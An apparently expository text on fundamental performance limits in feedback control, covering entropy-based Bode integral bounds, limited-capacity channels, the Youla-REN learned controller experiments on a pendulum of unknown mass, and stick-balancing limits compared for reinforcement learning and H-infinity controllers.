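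The fivefold reduction is compatible with the waterbed effect. For this controller, |S| is 0.1 for constant disturbances and 1.9 at the Nyquist frequency, and ln|S| averages zero across all frequencies. The loop amplifies disturbances at about 65% of frequencies, but this disturbance has little energy there. Fang, Chen and Ishii, in *Fundamental Limitations of Feedback and Networked Feedback Systems*, express the floor as a fraction of the disturbance's variance. The fraction is 0.19 here, and it is 1 only for white Gaussian noise, which no feedback can reduce.

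### What an unstable plant adds

Consider the plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + e(k), and let d be white Gaussian noise of variance 1. The argument so far shows that the variance of e is at least 1. A controller that does nothing achieves this minimum, but x then grows by 20% per step. The minimum is higher for controllers that stabilize the plant.

To see why, write the state after k steps as

x(k) = 1.2^k · [x(0) + e(0)/1.2 + e(1)/1.2² + … + e(k−1)/1.2^k].

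If the controller keeps the mean square of x(k) bounded, the bracket must shrink in proportion to 1.2^(−k). Anyone who recorded e could therefore calculate x(0) with an error that shrinks by a factor of 1.2 at each step, which yields three more decimal digits every 38 steps. So e carries at least log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bits per step about the initial state. This information comes on top of the entropy from the disturbance, which is independent of x(0). In general,

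entropy rate of e ≥ entropy rate of d + Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the λᵢ are the plant's unstable poles in discrete time. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, turn this into a bound on the variance for every causal controller that keeps the mean squared state bounded, and again include learned controllers. The floor rises by the product of the |λᵢ|², so here it is 1.2² = 1.44.

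A constant gain is enough to reach it. With z(k) = −g·x(k), the variance of e is 1 + g²/(1 − (1.2 − g)²).

| Gain g | Variance of e | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.64 | 10.3 |
| 0.367 | 1.44 | 3.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.65 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | 1.00 |

At g = 1.2 − 1/1.2 = 0.367, the loop amplifies every frequency by exactly 1.2. A neural network of any size can do as well as this single value of g, but no better.

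The signal e is the total input to the plant, and a designer may care more about x. The variance of x cannot fall below 1, because the latest disturbance always arrives before the controller can respond. A gain of 1.2 achieves this minimum. Between gains of 0.367 and 1.2, lowering the variance of either e or x raises the variance of the other. Standard linear-quadratic theory shows that no causal controller can improve on this trade-off when the noise is Gaussian, so these gains form a frontier. The designer can choose any point on the frontier between the two ends set by the plant.

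Zeros outside the unit circle, the discrete-time counterpart of right-half-plane zeros, raise the floor for a plant's output just as unstable poles raise it for the input. Fang and Zhu multiply the floor by the squared magnitude of each such zero. For example, the plant y(k) = e(k−1) − 2e(k−2) has a zero at 2. White noise of variance 1 gives y a variance of 5 without control, and no causal stabilizing controller can bring it below 4. A controller with access to the previous value of e reaches 4 by feeding half of that value back.

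### From entropy to a log-sensitivity integral

The power spectrum Φ(ω) of a signal describes how its variance divides among frequencies. For a stationary Gaussian signal, the entropy rate is ½ log₂(2πe) plus the average of log₂ √Φ(ω) over all frequencies. Let R(ω) = √(Φₑ(ω)/Φ_d(ω)), the factor by which the loop amplifies this disturbance at each frequency. Subtracting the two entropy rates gives

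(1/2π) · ∫₋π^π log₂ R(ω) dω ≥ Σ log₂|λᵢ|.

For a linear loop, R is |S|, and the formula matches the discrete-time version of Bode's integral except that "at least" replaces "equals". A nonlinear controller usually makes e non-Gaussian, but the inequality still holds because a Gaussian signal has the highest entropy rate for a given spectrum. A nonlinear controller therefore cannot achieve a better total than a linear one against a stationary Gaussian disturbance, though it can have a worse one.

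Researchers reached this result in stages. Iglesias and Zang showed in *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* that Bode's integral for linear systems is a difference between two entropy rates, and that this difference is zero if the open loop is globally exponentially stable. They extended the idea to a class of nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation* (2003). Martins and Dahleh added the argument about the initial state in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (2005). This argument accounts for the unstable poles of a linear plant and allows any causal controller that meets a technical condition on its memory.

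Stein calculated a minimum sensitivity peak of 1.73 for the X-29 with linear control laws. The same minimum applies to R with a neural network if the hardware keeps R at 1 beyond the usable bandwidth and the designer asks for the same performance at low frequencies.

The phase margin does not carry over in this way. R compares two spectra and does not measure how close a loop is to instability. R is also defined for one disturbance, and a nonlinear controller can have a different R for a stronger gust.

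Non-Gaussian disturbances leave a controller more room to reduce them. Fang, Chen and Ishii add a correction to the integral for how far each signal's entropy rate falls below that of a Gaussian signal with the same spectrum. For example, let w again be white Gaussian noise of variance 1 and let d(k) = w(k) + ½(w(k−1)² − 1). This disturbance has variance 1.5, and its values are uncorrelated, so no linear controller can reduce it. A nonlinear controller on a stable plant can reconstruct w(k−1) from past measurements and subtract the squared term, which leaves a variance of 1. R is then 0.82 at every frequency, so the loop amplifies nothing and the waterbed effect disappears. The variance still cannot fall below the entropy floor of 1.

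A continuous-time signal has no differential entropy rate, so *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2022) uses mutual information instead, calculated from the error in estimating the control signal from the past of e. With a linear plant and a linear controller, e carries information about the initial state at a rate equal to the sum of the unstable poles, multiplied by 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) to give bits per second. An unstable pole at 6 rad/s gives 8.7 bits per second.

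### Limited channels and advance information

The main theorem of Martins and Dahleh concerns a loop in which the measurements pass through a communication channel. Its capacity C is the highest rate, in bits per step, at which it can convey information reliably. The channel has to convey information about the initial state to stabilize the plant, and information about the disturbance to reduce it. They prove that reducing a disturbance costs at least as many bits as the area of reduction:

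(1/2π) · ∫ log₂(1/R) dω over the frequencies where R < 1 ≤ C − Σ log₂|λᵢ|.

Stabilizing the plant above takes 0.263 bits per step, so a channel that carries 1 bit per step has 0.737 bits left for reducing disturbances. If the designer uses all of that on the lowest quarter of the frequencies, the loop can reduce disturbances there by a factor of at most 2^(0.737/0.25) = 7.7. If the channel carries only 0.263 bits per step, the loop cannot reduce disturbances at any frequency. Unlimited capacity removes this constraint, but the integral in the previous section still applies.

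Noise in the channel also raises the largest amplification. For a channel with Gaussian noise, Fang, Chen and Ishii show that the largest amplification is at least √(1 + N/P) times the product of the |λᵢ|, where N is the noise power and P the permitted signal power. When N equals P, the minimum for the same plant rises from 1.2 to 1.70.

All these results assume that d(k) is new to the controller at step k. That assumption fails when the controller has a sensor that looks ahead, such as a camera that detects a bump before the wheel reaches it. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, analysed a controller that receives a preview of the disturbance through a channel of capacity C. The preview lowers the right side of the integral by C, so each bit per step can at most halve the geometric mean of R. For the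 plant above, one bit per step lowers the bound from 1.2 to 0.6.

Delayed information about the disturbance, however, cannot lower the floor in the simple loop above, because the proof already assumes the controller knows every past disturbance. Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015), in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, derived a separate bound for a controller that receives delayed information.

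If a policy with a camera outperforms a linear controller without one, the gain may come from the preview the camera provides. A fair comparison gives both controllers the same information.

### Nonlinear plants

*Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (Yüksel, 2018) generalizes the integral to plants of the form x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)) + B·u(k), where u is the command, w is noise and f is invertible in x. The average of log₂|J| replaces the sum of log₂|λᵢ|. J is the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of f, and |J| measures how much the plant stretches a small region of states. In a linear plant with only unstable poles, J is the same everywhere and the average equals the sum.

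In a nonlinear plant, the average is over the states that the closed loop visits, which depend on the controller. For example, a one-state plant might have a slope of 2 near equilibrium and 1.5 further away. A controller that holds the state near equilibrium needs 1 bit per step, while one that lets it move mostly in the outer region needs little more than log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits. The bound for one controller therefore does not apply to another. If the command's effect also depends on the state, J depends on the control law too.

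The smallest stretching gives a weaker limit that holds for every controller. In this example, no coding scheme or controller can make the plant statistically stable over a channel that carries less than 0.585 bits per step. Yüksel also bounds the long-run probability that the state lies within any fixed range. If noise adds directly to the state and the channel carries 0.3 bits per step, that probability is at most 1 − (0.585 − 0.3)/1 = 0.715.

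Another of his theorems shows that the assumption of stability can fail. If the controller's memory and the channel's messages can take only finitely many values, and the noise can be arbitrarily large, the state of an unstable one-state plant can escape and never return. Clipped commands cause the same problem. On the plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + e(k) with commands between −1 and 1, the strongest command can no longer offset the growth once x exceeds 5, and Gaussian noise will eventually push x past that point. For such hardware, the floor of 1.44 can apply only approximately, and only to a long run before the escape.

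### Largest deviations and adversaries

A low variance does not rule out rare large deviations. Fang and Zhu therefore also bound (E|e|^p)^(1/p) for every p of at least 1. This is the root mean square for p = 2, gives more weight to large deviations as p increases, and becomes the largest possible deviation in the limit. In that limit the bound is

largest |e| ≥ ½ · 2^h · Π|λᵢ|,

where h is the conditional entropy of the disturbance given its past and the product runs over the unstable poles.

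This bound can be far below the best a controller can achieve. Suppose d is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent from step to step, so that h is 1 bit. For the plant with λ = 1.2, the bound is 1.2, but the minimum is 2.2. The largest deviation of the state, X, is at least 1 because the controller cannot counter the latest disturbance in time. When x is at X, the command must be at most −(0.2X + 1) to keep the next state within X even if d is 1. The command is then at least 1.2 in size, and a disturbance in the same direction adds 1. A gain of 1.2 attains the minimum of 2.2.

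Fang and Zhu infer from the conditions for equality that, with a Gaussian disturbance, the optimal controller must be nonlinear unless p = 2. This does not follow, because a controller can be optimal without reaching the bound. For example, with a stable plant and white Gaussian noise, any command adds to d a quantity independent of it, which cannot lower E|e|^p for any p ≥ 1. A zero command, which is a linear control law, is therefore optimal.

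The entropy bounds also assume a random disturbance. If an adversary's disturbance is a fixed function of the past, its conditional entropy is minus infinity and the bound is trivial. A limit on average performance also limits worst-case performance, because the worst disturbance is at least as bad as a random one, but an adversary may be able to make performance much worse than that limit.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves a worst-case limit without using entropy. The plant is x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) and starts at zero. The controller's only information about a is that it lies between −Δ and Δ. An adversary chooses a and the disturbances w, which may not exceed 1 in size. It first applies a disturbance of size 1 in the same direction as the command u(0), so x(1) is at least 1 in size. This step reveals nothing about a, because a multiplies a state of zero.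 The adversary can therefore still choose a = Δ or a = −Δ so that a·x(1) has the same sign as the next command, u(1), and push in that direction again. The state then reaches at least 1 + Δ in size under any causal controller.

If the controller chooses commands at random, the expected peak is still at least 1 + Δ, even if the adversary fixes its disturbances in advance and knows only the probabilities of the controller's choices. When a is known, however, the command u = −a·x keeps the state within 1. The extra Δ results from not knowing the plant, and a policy trained on one value of a can avoid it.

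## What a nonlinear learned controller can gain: the Youla-REN experiments

In the last example, a controller designed without knowledge of the plant could not keep the deviation as small as one designed with it. A policy can try to recover this loss by learning about the plant while it operates. Such a policy is nonlinear because it multiplies new measurements by gains that depend on earlier ones. Nonlinear policies can also exploit non-Gaussian disturbances, as the previous section showed. But they have no advantage over linear ones against the worst disturbance on a known linear plant.

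### Known plants and the worst disturbance

On a linear plant that does not change over time, neither time-varying nor nonlinear controllers can achieve a lower worst-case energy gain (the H-infinity norm) than the best linear time-invariant controller. Feintuch and Francis (1985) proved this for time-varying controllers in *Uniformly optimal control of linear feedback systems*, and Khargonekar and Poolla (1986) proved it for nonlinear controllers in *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants*.

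The plant y(k) = e(k−1) − 2e(k−2) from the previous section illustrates why. Suppose that a disturbance d adds to its output. A command of 1 at step 0 moves the output by 1 at step 1 and by −2 at step 2. It therefore adds 1/2 − 2/4 = 0 to the sum

y(0) + y(1)/2 + y(2)/4 + y(3)/8 + …

Later commands also add nothing to this sum, so as long as the commands stay bounded, the sum depends only on the disturbance. This holds whether a fixed gain or a neural network chose the commands. If d(k) = 1/2^k, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the output has at least as much energy as the disturbance.

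Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum (1985), in *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation*, give a general proof that time-varying linear controllers cannot achieve a lower norm than the best time-invariant one. They split the error into a part that no command can reach and a remainder. The unreachable part sets a minimum for the norm, and a time-invariant controller attains that minimum.

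### A plant with an uncertain gain

The same paper reaches the opposite conclusion for model error. Its example is the plant

x(k+1) = 3x(k) + u(k), y(k) = c·(x(k) + u(k)),

where c is an unknown constant, such as the strength of an actuator. The plant has an unstable pole at 3 and a zero at 2, both outside the unit circle. A linear time-invariant controller can stabilize it for every c between a and b only if b/a is below 2.25.

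Khargonekar and colleagues widen this range with a linear controller that alternates between two rules. It sends −18 times the current measurement at odd steps and −108 times the previous measurement at even steps. Over each pair of steps, this multiplies the state by 9/(1 + 18c). They use the controller for values of c from 0.5 to 5, a ratio of 10, where the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The formula also shows that the controller stabilizes the system for every c above 4/9.

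This controller sends commands in pairs, with the second always six times the first, and doesn't estimate c. The plant's response to such a pair, observed once every two steps, has its zero at 0 instead of 2. Because this zero is inside the unit circle, a strong controller no longer destabilizes the loop.

The wider range does not improve disturbance rejection. For this pole and zero, the sensitivity norm is at least (2·3 − 1)/(3 − 2) = 5 under any stabilizing controller, even if c is known. The alternating controller does much worse. With c = 1, a disturbance of 1 at every odd step makes the output reach 52 at every even step.

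The example also assumes that the plant responds within the same step. Most computer-controlled plants respond at least one step later, and the method gives a smaller improvement for these. In the paper's example of such a plant, the tolerable ratio rises from 1.116 to 1.45.

### Learning a constant during operation

An adaptive controller estimates the unknown constant and adjusts its commands. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) treats this as a game in which an adversary picks the plant once from a known list and picks a new disturbance at every step. The controller can accumulate evidence about the plant because the choice of plant affects every measurement, but past disturbances need not reveal anything about the next one.

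Rantzer's example is a double integrator, a plant in which force changes speed and speed changes position. The sign of the command is unknown, so a push to the right may accelerate the plant to the left. At each step, the controller compares the plant's motion with the motion expected without a command. If the commands have mostly pushed the plant in the expected direction, the controller keeps its current sign. Otherwise, it uses the opposite one. Rantzer proves that the energy gain from disturbances to a weighted combination of state and command is at most 19.

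He states that no linear feedback can stabilize this plant for both signs, but that is true only of time-invariant feedback. Khargonekar and colleagues proved that a single periodic linear controller can stabilize every plant in a finite list. It cycles through controllers, one for each plant, and the one that matches the actual plant brings it to rest within a fixed number of steps.

An adversary can also interfere with learning. The worst disturbance in Rantzer's example grows exponentially, which keeps the latest state large compared with the earlier data and prevents the controller from estimating the sign with confidence. In a simulation with random noise, Rantzer reversed the sign after ten steps. The controller then took longer to adapt than it had at the start, because it had accumulated evidence for the old sign.

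The guaranteed gain depends on how much the controller has to learn. For first-order plants, *l2 gain bounded adaptive control of a first order linear system* (Rantzer, 2004) reports that no single controller achieves a bounded gain for all parameter values. If the designer knows a bound on the parameter, a standard adaptive controller has a gain that grows at most linearly with that bound. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) cites a lower bound on the gain that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper's own algorithm shows how such large gains arise. It identifies the plant with a series of increasingly large test commands, because the state may be growing during the tests.

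Adaptation also helps less when the uncertainty extends beyond a few constants. Georgiou, Pascoal and Khargonekar (1987), in *Nonlinear Time-Varying Controllers for Uniform Stabilization*, considered plants that may differ from the model in any way up to a given size. They found no advantage in nonlinear or time-varying control for certain robust stabilization problems with such plants. This is probably because two such plants can behave alike for a long time before they differ, so early observations don't distinguish them.

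### The Youla parameterization

These adaptive controllers follow rules that people derived by hand. To search for a better rule with a neural network, a designer needs a broad set of policies that all keep the loop stable. In the 1970s, Youla and Kučera independently found such a set for linear controllers. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a nonlinear version of it.

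The construction starts with a base controller that already stabilizes the plant, and an observer, which simulates the plant and predicts each measurement. The difference ỹ between the actual and predicted measurements is the "surprise". For a linear plant, the policy is

u = −K·x̂ + Q(ỹ),

where x̂ is the observer's estimate of the state, K is the base controller's gain and Q is any stable system, linear or not. If the model is exact, a command changes the measurement and the prediction equally, so ỹ depends only on disturbances, sensor noise and the initial estimation error. Q therefore does not form a new feedback loop, and the closed loop has the form

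z = T₀d + T₁Q(T₂d),

where z contains the state and the command, and d contains the disturbances and sensor noise. T₀, T₁ and T₂ are stable linear systems that do not depend on Q. For the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) + d(k) with a measured state, ỹ is simply the previous disturbance. Choosing Q then means choosing how to respond to past disturbances.

In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) proved that this form covers every stabilizing controller and no others. Stability here means that trajectories from different starting states converge exponentially, and that the difference between two responses is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their disturbances. To find the Q for a given controller, they connect that controller to the observer and subtract the base controller's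 command. The parameterization cannot avoid the plant's limits, because the plant's zeros and delays also appear in T₁.

For Q, both studies use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a linear system with memory whose signals also pass through a layer of nonlinear neurons. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) found a formula that turns any list of numbers into the weights of a stable network. Ordinary gradient training can therefore change these numbers without producing an unstable Q. An older method had to project the weights back onto a set of stable networks after every training step. With 140 neurons, Wang and colleagues measured 37 seconds per training epoch for that method and 0.18 seconds for theirs. They also proved that a large enough REN can approximate any stable Q as closely as desired for bounded inputs.

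The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear plants with partial measurements. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which, under a constant disturbance, the trajectories from two starting states never converge, although both remain bounded.

### A pendulum of unknown mass

Barbara and colleagues tested the combination, which they call Youla-REN, on a simulated, linearized pendulum on a cart. The pendulum is 10 m long, the cart weighs 1 kg, and the pendulum's mass is a constant between 0.14 and 0.35 kg that is not given to the policy. The mass has little effect on the unstable pole, which lies between 1.06 and 1.15 rad/s, but the force with which the leaning pendulum pushes the cart is proportional to the mass, so it varies by a factor of 2.5.

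The base controller is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which combines an observer with linear feedback to minimize average squared error and control effort. Its design assumes a mass of 0.2 kg, but the observer's noise settings were chosen so that the controller stabilizes the pendulum over the whole range of masses. Each training step simulated 64 pendulums with random masses and starting states.

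With the wrong mass, the observer's prediction error depends on the commands, so Q becomes part of a feedback loop. To keep this loop stable, the designers limited Q's gain according to the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if the gain around the loop is below 1. They also added a filter that lets Q react strongly to fast-changing prediction errors but only weakly to slow ones.

The experiments compared the Youla-REN policy with several alternatives. A residual policy adds a learned correction to the base controller but acts on the raw measurements instead of the surprises. A black-box policy has neither a base controller nor an observer. Some alternatives use an LSTM, a common recurrent network without a stability guarantee.

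| Policy | Stability guarantee | Result with varying mass |
|---|---|---|
| Youla-REN | Yes | Stable, with near-optimal cost over the whole range |
| Youla form with linear Q | Yes | Much higher cost |
| Youla-REN without the filter | Yes | Higher cost |
| Residual policy with a REN | Yes | Far higher cost |
| Residual policy with an LSTM | No | Good over most of the range, unstable for light pendulums |
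| Black-box LSTM | No | Similar final cost in its better runs, but unstable in longer tests |
| Black-box feedforward network | No | Did not reliably stabilize the pendulum |

The residual policy with a REN did badly because of the limit on its gain. Commands affect the raw measurements much more than they affect the prediction errors, so the small-gain theorem only allows a weaker correction when the policy uses raw measurements. Calculated from the published settings, the gain limit on Q is about 230 times higher in the Youla form.

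The residual LSTM behaved almost like the Youla-REN within the training period and diverged soon afterwards. In one test, the instability was apparent at six times the training length. Black-box LSTMs also needed many more training epochs than the Youla-REN to reach a similar cost. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training runs or better tuning might produce stable black-box policies. The Youla-REN is a better policy for the same plant and measurements, so the LSTMs failed because of inadequate training.

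The same problem occurred on a plant with no uncertainty, a classic LQG example whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin. Residual policies trained on 100-second runs seemed stable over that time but diverged in longer tests, while the Youla-REN came close to the optimal cost. The optimal controller for this plant is linear, so no nonlinear policy could have done better.

For the pendulum, an LQG controller that is given the mass and adjusts its gains over time sets a lower bound on the cost of any policy that is not given the mass. This holds because the plant is linear for each mass, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The Youla-REN's cost was above this bound but very close to that of an LQG controller that is given the mass and uses fixed gains. An LQG controller designed only for 0.2 kg did not match the Youla-REN over the range of masses. The plant therefore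 imposes a tradeoff between performance at the nominal mass and tolerance of other masses only to the extent that no policy can close the remaining gap between the Youla-REN and the lower bound.

It is less certain whether linear control is to blame. Barbara and colleagues trained a linear Q under a gain limit that is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and they did not compute the best linear controller for the whole range of masses. Khargonekar and colleagues proved that time-invariant linear controllers fail for the uncertain gain c beyond a ratio of 2.25, but the evidence for the pendulum is experimental and covers only masses within the training range, which the designers knew in advance.

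Barbara and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear Q learned to adapt to the mass. The costs are consistent with this, but the study did not test whether the network's internal state tracks the mass. The entropy bounds would apply even if the controller knew the mass exactly. At 50 samples per second, the unstable pole forces any stabilizing policy to amplify Gaussian disturbances at the plant's input by a geometric mean of at least 2.1% for the lightest pendulum and 2.3% for the heaviest.

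## Balancing a stick by sight: people, reinforcement learning and robust control

The pendulum in the Youla-REN experiments was hard to control because the policy did not know its mass. A pendulum of known mass is also hard to control if the sensor measures the wrong point on it. Leong and Doyle calculated this effect for a person balancing a stick on the palm of the hand in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016). Their result is a limit set by the plant, and researchers later used it as a benchmark for policies that balance a simulated stick using a camera.

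### What the eye can miss

Leong and Doyle treat the hand as a cart that moves along a line and the stick as a pendulum on top of it. For small tilts, the equations of motion are

(M + m)·ẍ + m·l·θ̈ = u and ẍ + l·θ̈ = g·θ,

where x is the hand's position, θ the tilt, u the force on the hand, M the mass of the arm, m the mass of the stick and g the acceleration due to gravity. The effective length l belongs to an equivalent pendulum with all its mass at the tip. For a uniform stick it is two thirds of the actual length, so l = 1 m describes a stick 1.5 m long.

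The eye tracks one point on the stick, at height l₀. It measures this point's horizontal position, z = x + l₀·θ, with some error n. The total delay from the eye to the hand, τ, is typically 0.3 seconds.

The unstable pole is p = √((M + m)g/(M·l)). For a light stick this is close to √(g/l), or 3.1 rad/s if l is 1 m, so a small tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds. A shorter stick falls faster, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

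The plant also has a right-half-plane zero, q = √(g/(l − l₀)), if the watched point lies below the effective length. The zero arises because the hand can move so that the watched point stays still while the stick turns about it like a pendulum of length l − l₀ and falls over at the rate q. The eye sees no motion. If the watched point lies above the effective length, the hidden motion is a swing that does not grow, and the plant has no right-half-plane zero.

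Lowering the watched point brings q closer to p. They are equal at the height l·m/(M + m), where the watched point is the common centre of mass of the arm and the stick. For a very light stick, this point is in the hand. Only the force u moves the centre of mass sideways, so its position contains no information about the tilt, and no controller can balance the stick by watching it.

### The lower limit on noise amplification

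A lower limit on the peak of T, the response to sensor error, follows in the same way as the earlier one for S. T equals 1 at the unstable pole, and because of the zero and the delay it must contain the factors (q − s)/(q + s) and e^(−τs). Dividing T by these factors leaves its peak unchanged, and at s = p the quotient equals e^(τp)·(q + p)/(q − p). Hence

ln(peak of |T|) ≥ τp + ln|(p + q)/(p − q)|.

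The second term applies only if the watched point lies below the effective length. In this idealized model, linear controllers can come as close to the limit as desired. The table gives values for a light stick.

| Effective length | Watched height | Delay | Lowest peak of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.3 s | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.2 s | 1.9 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 s | 4.8 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 3.8 |
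| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 15 |
| 1 m | 0.25 m | 0.3 s | 36 |

Halving the stick's length raises the lowest peak from 2.6 to 3.8, but looking halfway up the longer stick raises it to 15. Leong and Doyle conclude that a badly placed sensor can do more harm than a more unstable plant. They also argue that a heavy stick is hardly more difficult to balance than a light one, apart from the effort of holding it. For a 70 kg person balancing a 20 kg gym bar with an effective length of 1 m, the extra mass raises the lowest peak only from 2.6 to 2.8 if the person watches the point at the effective length. If the person looks halfway up, the lowest peak rises from 15 to 22 because p moves closer to q.

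The peak rises further if the controller also has to ignore fast sensor noise. For the stick, Leong and Doyle write the weighted integral for T mentioned earlier as

(1/π) · ∫₋∞^∞ ln|T(jω)| · p/(p² + ω²) dω ≥ τp + ln|(p + q)/(p − q)|.

Suppose |T| must stay below 0.1 at frequencies above 5 Hz, which carry about 6% of the weight. For the 1 m stick with a 0.3-second delay, the lowest peak rises from 2.6 to 3.2 for a person who watches the effective length, and from 15 to 21 for one who looks halfway up.

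The comparison with people is only qualitative. Leong and Doyle invite readers to balance an extendable pointer while a cap blocks their peripheral vision, and say that balancing becomes harder and finally impossible in the order the formula predicts. They attribute the skill of trained people partly to a shorter delay. They also plot |T| for a controller with a constant gain of 10 and note that it peaks between 1 and 2 Hz, where real sticks sway. However, a constant gain of 10 cannot balance the stick in their model, because the denominator of T is negative at s = 0 and positive for large s, which gives the closed loop an unstable pole. The agreement in frequency is therefore weak evidence.

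A person also feels where the hand is, which the model leaves out. With both x and z, the brain could compute the tilt as (z − x)/l₀, and the right-half-plane zero would disappear. Looking low on the stick would still make balancing harder, because dividing by a small l₀ magnifies errors in both measurements.

### An adversary who can change every reading slightly

The peak of |T| describes the response to a sine wave. Adversarial training usually assumes a different kind of error, an observation perturbation that may follow any pattern but may not change a reading by more than ε. In a linear loop that samples its sensor, the resulting output is

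z(k) = −Σ h(i)·n(k − i),

where h is the impulse response of T, the output that follows a single unit error. The adversary does the most damage by giving each n(k − i) the size ε and the sign that makes all the terms add up. The output then reaches ε·Σ|h(i)|. *Interval peak-to-peak observers for continuous- and discrete-time systems* (2015) defines the corresponding quantity for continuous time, the largest output peak that an input with a peak of 1 can cause.

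At any frequency, |T| is the magnitude of Σ h(i)·e^(−jωi), which cannot exceed Σ|h(i)|. The worst output is therefore at least ε times the peak of |T|, so the plant limit also applies to bounded perturbations. With any linear controller, an adversary who can shift each reading by up to 1 cm can move the measured point by at least 2.6 cm if the sensor measures the 1 m stick at its effective length, and by at least 15 cm if it measures the midpoint. A sine wave at the frequency of the peak is enough to do this.

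*Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) proves a bound in the other direction: for a stable linear system with one input, one output and n state variables, the worst peak is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm. Lowering the peak of |T| therefore also limits the adversary, but only loosely, since the factor is 17 with eight state variables. Designers can instead minimize the worst peak directly, a problem that goes back to work by Vidyasagar, Boyd, Doyle, Dahleh and Pearson in 1986 and 1987 (cited in *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, 2022).

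This reasoning does not cover neural networks, because they have no impulse response. Khargonekar and Poolla's theorem extends the limit to nonlinear controllers for the worst-case energy gain, but a bounded perturbation requires a limit on the peak. A separate argument gives a somewhat weaker limit on the peak.

Two copies of the same stick start with tiny tilts in opposite directions. As long as the controller receives the same readings from both, it sends both the same commands, and the distance between the two watched points grows as e^(pt). The adversary can keep the readings identical by shifting each reading to the midpoint between the watched points, until the points are 2ε apart. Different readings then reach the controller, but they cannot affect the hand for another τ seconds. By then the points are 2ε·e^(τp) apart, so at least one is ε·e^(τp) or more from its target. For the 1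 m stick watched at its effective length, this lower bound is 2.6ε, the same as for linear controllers.

If the sensor watches a lower point, the zero raises the limit. The integral of e^(−qt)·z over time does not depend on the commands, just as the weighted sum in the previous section did not. The controller can therefore keep the watched points from drifting too far apart only by letting them stay apart for longer. With this constraint, the limit becomes ε·e^(τp)·q/(q − p) if q is above p, which is 8.7ε for a sensor that watches the midpoint. No causal policy can get below this limit in the linear model, however large the network and however long its training. Linear controllers cannot get below 15ε, and the argument does not settle whether a nonlinear policy could achieve a value between 8.7ε and 15ε.

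A network that estimates position from camera images is accurate near its training images and less reliable elsewhere, so an estimation error that moves the stick can lead to a larger error at the next step. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) gives conditions under which the error stays bounded. These conditions require a controller whose state responds only weakly to perception errors, and the controllability and observability of the plant limit how weak that response can be. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study a separate problem, in which the camera's noise differs from the noise in the training data.

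### Learned controllers with a camera

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether learned controllers follow the same pattern. They simulated a 1 m stick on a cart, with a camera facing it. They hid the top of the stick to lower its highest visible point from 1.0 m to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 m. The controllers received only the position of this point. A run lasted at most 500 steps of 0.02 seconds and ended early if the cart moved more than 0.6 m or the stick tilted by more than 15 degrees. The initial tilt was at most 2.9 degrees.

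The controllers received either the exact position or a neural network's estimate of it from depth images or ordinary colour images. The network was trained on 40,000 labelled pictures for each height. Its typical error was 0.03% of the position's range for depth images and 0.25% for colour images.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining a controller. In the first, they trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it a reward of 1 for each step the stick stayed up. The policy received the last 200 position estimates, which covered four seconds. In the second, they pushed the cart with random forces and fitted a linear model with four state variables to the recorded forces and positions. They then used robust-control software to compute an H-infinity controller that tolerates errors in this model.

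The table shows the average number of steps and the share of runs that reached step 500. The H-infinity figures are medians over seven repetitions.

| Visible height | RL, exact | H-infinity, exact | RL, depth | H-infinity, depth | RL, colour | H-infinity, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 500, 100% | 380, 76% | 500, 100% | 396, 66% | 420, 58% | 361, 35% |
| 0.9 m | 500, 100% | 296, 57% | 500, 99% | 241, 41% | 252, 1% | 229, 31% |
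| 0.8 m | 500, 100% | 127, 26% | 471, 69% | 90, 0% | 125, 0% | 24, 0% |
| 0.7 m | 89, 0% | 14, 0% | 93, 0% | 4, 0% | 81, 0% | 6, 0% |

Hiding more of the stick made both kinds of controller worse in nearly every case. It also made noise more harmful, as the bound predicts. Replacing the exact position with colour images shortened the reinforcement learning runs by an average of 80 steps at 1.0 m and 375 steps at 0.8 m. Reinforcement learning averaged more steps than the H-infinity controller throughout, but with colour images at 0.9 m only 1% of its runs reached the end, compared with 31% for the H-infinity controller.

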